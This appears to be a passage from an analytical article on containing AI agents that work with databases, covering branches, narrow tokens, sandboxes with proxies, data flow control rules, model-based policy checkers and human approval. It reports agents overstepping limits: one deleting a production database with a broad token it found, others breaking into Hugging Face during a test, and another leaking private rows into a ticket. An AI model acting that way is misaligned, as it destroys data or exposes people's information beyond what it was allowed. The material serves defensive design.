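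Disclosure is the most obvious risk, since an agent can still read customer records in a branch or through a read-only token. Deleting the branch or revoking the token afterwards doesn't take the records back from an outsider who has already read them.

Actions in the outside world are just as hard to reverse. Ang and colleagues compare an agent that estimates a company's revenue with one that also corrects its accounts and files its tax return. Someone can throw away a wrong estimate, but the tax office already has the return, which is legally binding. Restoring the accounts to an earlier point could make matters worse, because the company's records would no longer show what it had filed.

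A branch also doesn't protect against a wrong change that somebody approves. Suppose an agent recalculates 4,000 prices on a branch and gets 1% of them wrong. If a reviewer checks 20 at random before the merge, the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the 40 wrong prices will probably reach customers. The merge permission controls who may approve the change, but it doesn't make them check it properly. TechTarget reported that in a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking tools, 96% didn't trust AI-written code to be correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. Because a wrong price looks much like a right one, reviews of changed data are probably no more thorough.

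The last gap is that a narrow token doesn't limit an agent that finds a broader one elsewhere. Docker addresses this by running the agent in a small virtual machine that contains the project's folder but not the engineer's home directory or saved keys. The agent can reach the network only through a proxy outside the machine, which works much like a credential broker but lets through only requests to approved sites.

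A boundary around PocketOS's agent would have stopped it if the token had been outside the project's folder, or if Railway hadn't been on the proxy's list of approved sites. But if the task required Railway, the site would have had to be on that list. Docker's example list approves whole sites rather than particular kinds of request, so an agent with the broad token in its folder could still have sent the deletion request. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that in July 2026 agents in one of OpenAI's security evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company outside the test, so boundaries need testing too.

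### Rules about how data may be used

Ang and colleagues propose a further kind of limit for databases, called data flow control. It determines which data may move from a source, such as a table or file, to a destination, or sink, such as another table, a prompt or an outside service. It also determines what an agent may derive from the data on the way. Ordinary permissions, by contrast, determine who may read or change a table.

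They use the example of an agent that prepares tax returns. It may read a table of credit card receipts and write to a table of business expenses, and it does both in one query that copies each receipt and estimates how much of it the company can deduct. The query needs both permissions, so roles can't stop it from breaking the tax rules. In the example, a company may deduct at most half the cost of a meal. The corresponding rule has Receipts as its source and Expenses as its sink, with this condition:

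`Expenses.biz_use <= 0.5 OR Receipts.category != 'Meal'`

`biz_use` is the share of the cost that the agent claims for business, and `!=` means "is not equal to". A new expense passes if that share is at most half or if its receipt isn't for a meal.

| Expense the agent tries to add | Category on the receipt | Share claimed | At most half? | Not a meal? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak dinner, claimed in full | Meal | 1.0 | No | No | Blocked |
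| Steak dinner, half claimed | Meal | 0.5 | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Train ticket, claimed in full | Travel | 1.0 | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Steak dinner wrongly filed as travel, claimed in full | Travel | 1.0 | No | Yes | Allowed |

For a $120 dinner, the agent can add $60 to the expenses but not the full $120, however it words the query. The last row shows that the rule is only as reliable as the data it uses. If the agent is also allowed to edit receipts, it can change the category and then claim the full amount.

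The condition has to refer to both tables, because the agent's query doesn't copy the category into the expenses table. Ang and colleagues say that existing database mechanisms can't guarantee such a rule. That seems too strong for this example, because a Postgres trigger, a small program that runs whenever a row changes, could use the receipt's number to look up its category. It would be much harder to write a trigger that still worked when an agent combined thirty receipts into a single expense.

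Data flow control handles that case through provenance, the record of which input rows contributed to each result. Saving this record for every query could make queries more than 10,000 times slower. Ang and colleagues instead add a layer that rewrites the agent's query to include the rule's condition, which the database engine checks as it runs the query. Engines often rearrange a query to run it faster, so the rule must depend only on which receipts an expense came from, not on the order of the steps. In their own tests on five engines, including Postgres, the rules added almost no time to TPC-H, a standard set of business queries.

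Another rule could require every expense to match a receipt. If the model hallucinated a Porsche purchase and tried to add it, the database would reject the row because it had no matching receipt. Branches and tokens can't catch this error, because the agent has permission to add expenses and the invented one looks normal.

Rules that apply to one query at a time can miss leaks that come from combining answers. For example, an agent may be allowed to report total travel costs but not any one person's. It asks for a department's total and gets $48,200, then asks for the total without one employee and gets $45,900. Each query obeys the rule, but together they reveal that the employee spent $2,300. To prevent this, the database would have to store earlier answers and check what an agent could learn by combining them.

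An agent can also carry data out of the database. At General Analysis's imaginary support desk, the agent read a private table and then wrote what it had read into a customer's ticket. A rule could stop a single query from copying the private table into the tickets. But if the agent reads the rows with one query and types their contents into another, the engine receives the contents as new text with no recorded source. A rule that every ticket must come from stored data would block this, but it would also stop the agent from writing ordinary replies. Ang and colleagues acknowledge that tracking provenance inside the database is not enough once data passes through files, prompts and other programs. Tracking it through all of these remains a research goal, so data flow control currently prevents only some disclosures.

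### Two models as policy checkers

A simpler alternative is to ask a language model whether each query breaks a rule. Ang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which PocketOS's agent also used. They gave each model a query, the first 100 rows of its result and a simple rule, such as that the average quantity must be below 30. On 13 queries from TPC-H, the models reached an F1 score of only 0.4 and took 0.8 to 2.2 seconds per check.

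F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of a checker's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real violations that it catches. If P is precision and R is recall, the score is:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

A perfect checker has an F1 score of 1. A checker that catches every violation but raises three false alarms for each correct one wastes people's time but lets no violation through. It has a precision of 0.25, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.4. A checker that raises no false alarms but misses three out of four violations has the same F1 score. Ang and colleagues don't report precision and recall separately, so their result shows that the models made many mistakes but not how dangerous the mistakes were.

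The test is narrow in other ways. It used only thirteen queries, and an average may depend on rows after the first hundred, which the models couldn't see. A model that could run SQL might have calculated the average. Checking arithmetic is also a different skill from noticing that nobody asked for a database to be deleted. And Ang and colleagues are developing the alternative, so they had an interest in a poor result. The test supports the modest conclusion that a rule a database can calculate exactly should go in the database. It provides little evidence about rules that depend on what a user wanted, which a database can't calculate.

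### What approvals and training still add

A person's approval can help most with those rules, provided the person gets few enough requests to read them. In August 2026, an Amazon team described an agent that investigates faults in the service behind Kiro. Somarouthu (2026) reports in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information and that the team can hold the rest for approval. In one case, the agent produced a diagnosis and a recommendation less than 14 minutes after an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. The engineer on duty read them and decided what to do.

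At that rate, 1,000 tool calls would include about 31 that could change something, few enough for a person to review. An agent that builds an app might write in half of its calls, and nobody will read 500 requests carefully. Zhang and colleagues warn that people tend to disable security measures that get in their way. It therefore makes sense to let an agent write freely on a branch and require approval only when a change will reach production or leave the company. Reads, which Somarouthu describes as safe, don't damage data but can disclose it, so an agent that reads customers' data also needs a limit on where it can send that data.

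The contribution of training is harder to judge because the evidence reported in 2026 is mainly individual incidents, such as the PocketOS deletion and the outage that Kiro reportedly caused. These cases show that agents still take destructive actions, but not how often, since nobody has counted the harmless sessions. They also can't show whether agents make such mistakes more often than programmers do.

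Even so, a lower error rate would be valuable. Suppose a company runs 50,000 agent sessions a year and an agent attempts a harmful deletion in one of every 10,000. Better training that made these attempts ten times as rare would reduce them from five a year to one every two years. The host's soft delete would probably let the company reverse each deletion, but customers might still lose service for an hour each time. Training would prevent most of those outages, which soft delete can't do.

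Training matters even more for actions that nobody can reverse. If a shop's agent emails customers, the shop has to give it a credential that sends email. A host can limit how many messages the agent sends and to which addresses, but it can't tell whether a message promises a refund that the shop never agreed to. The model's judgement, or a person who reads the message first, has to catch that.
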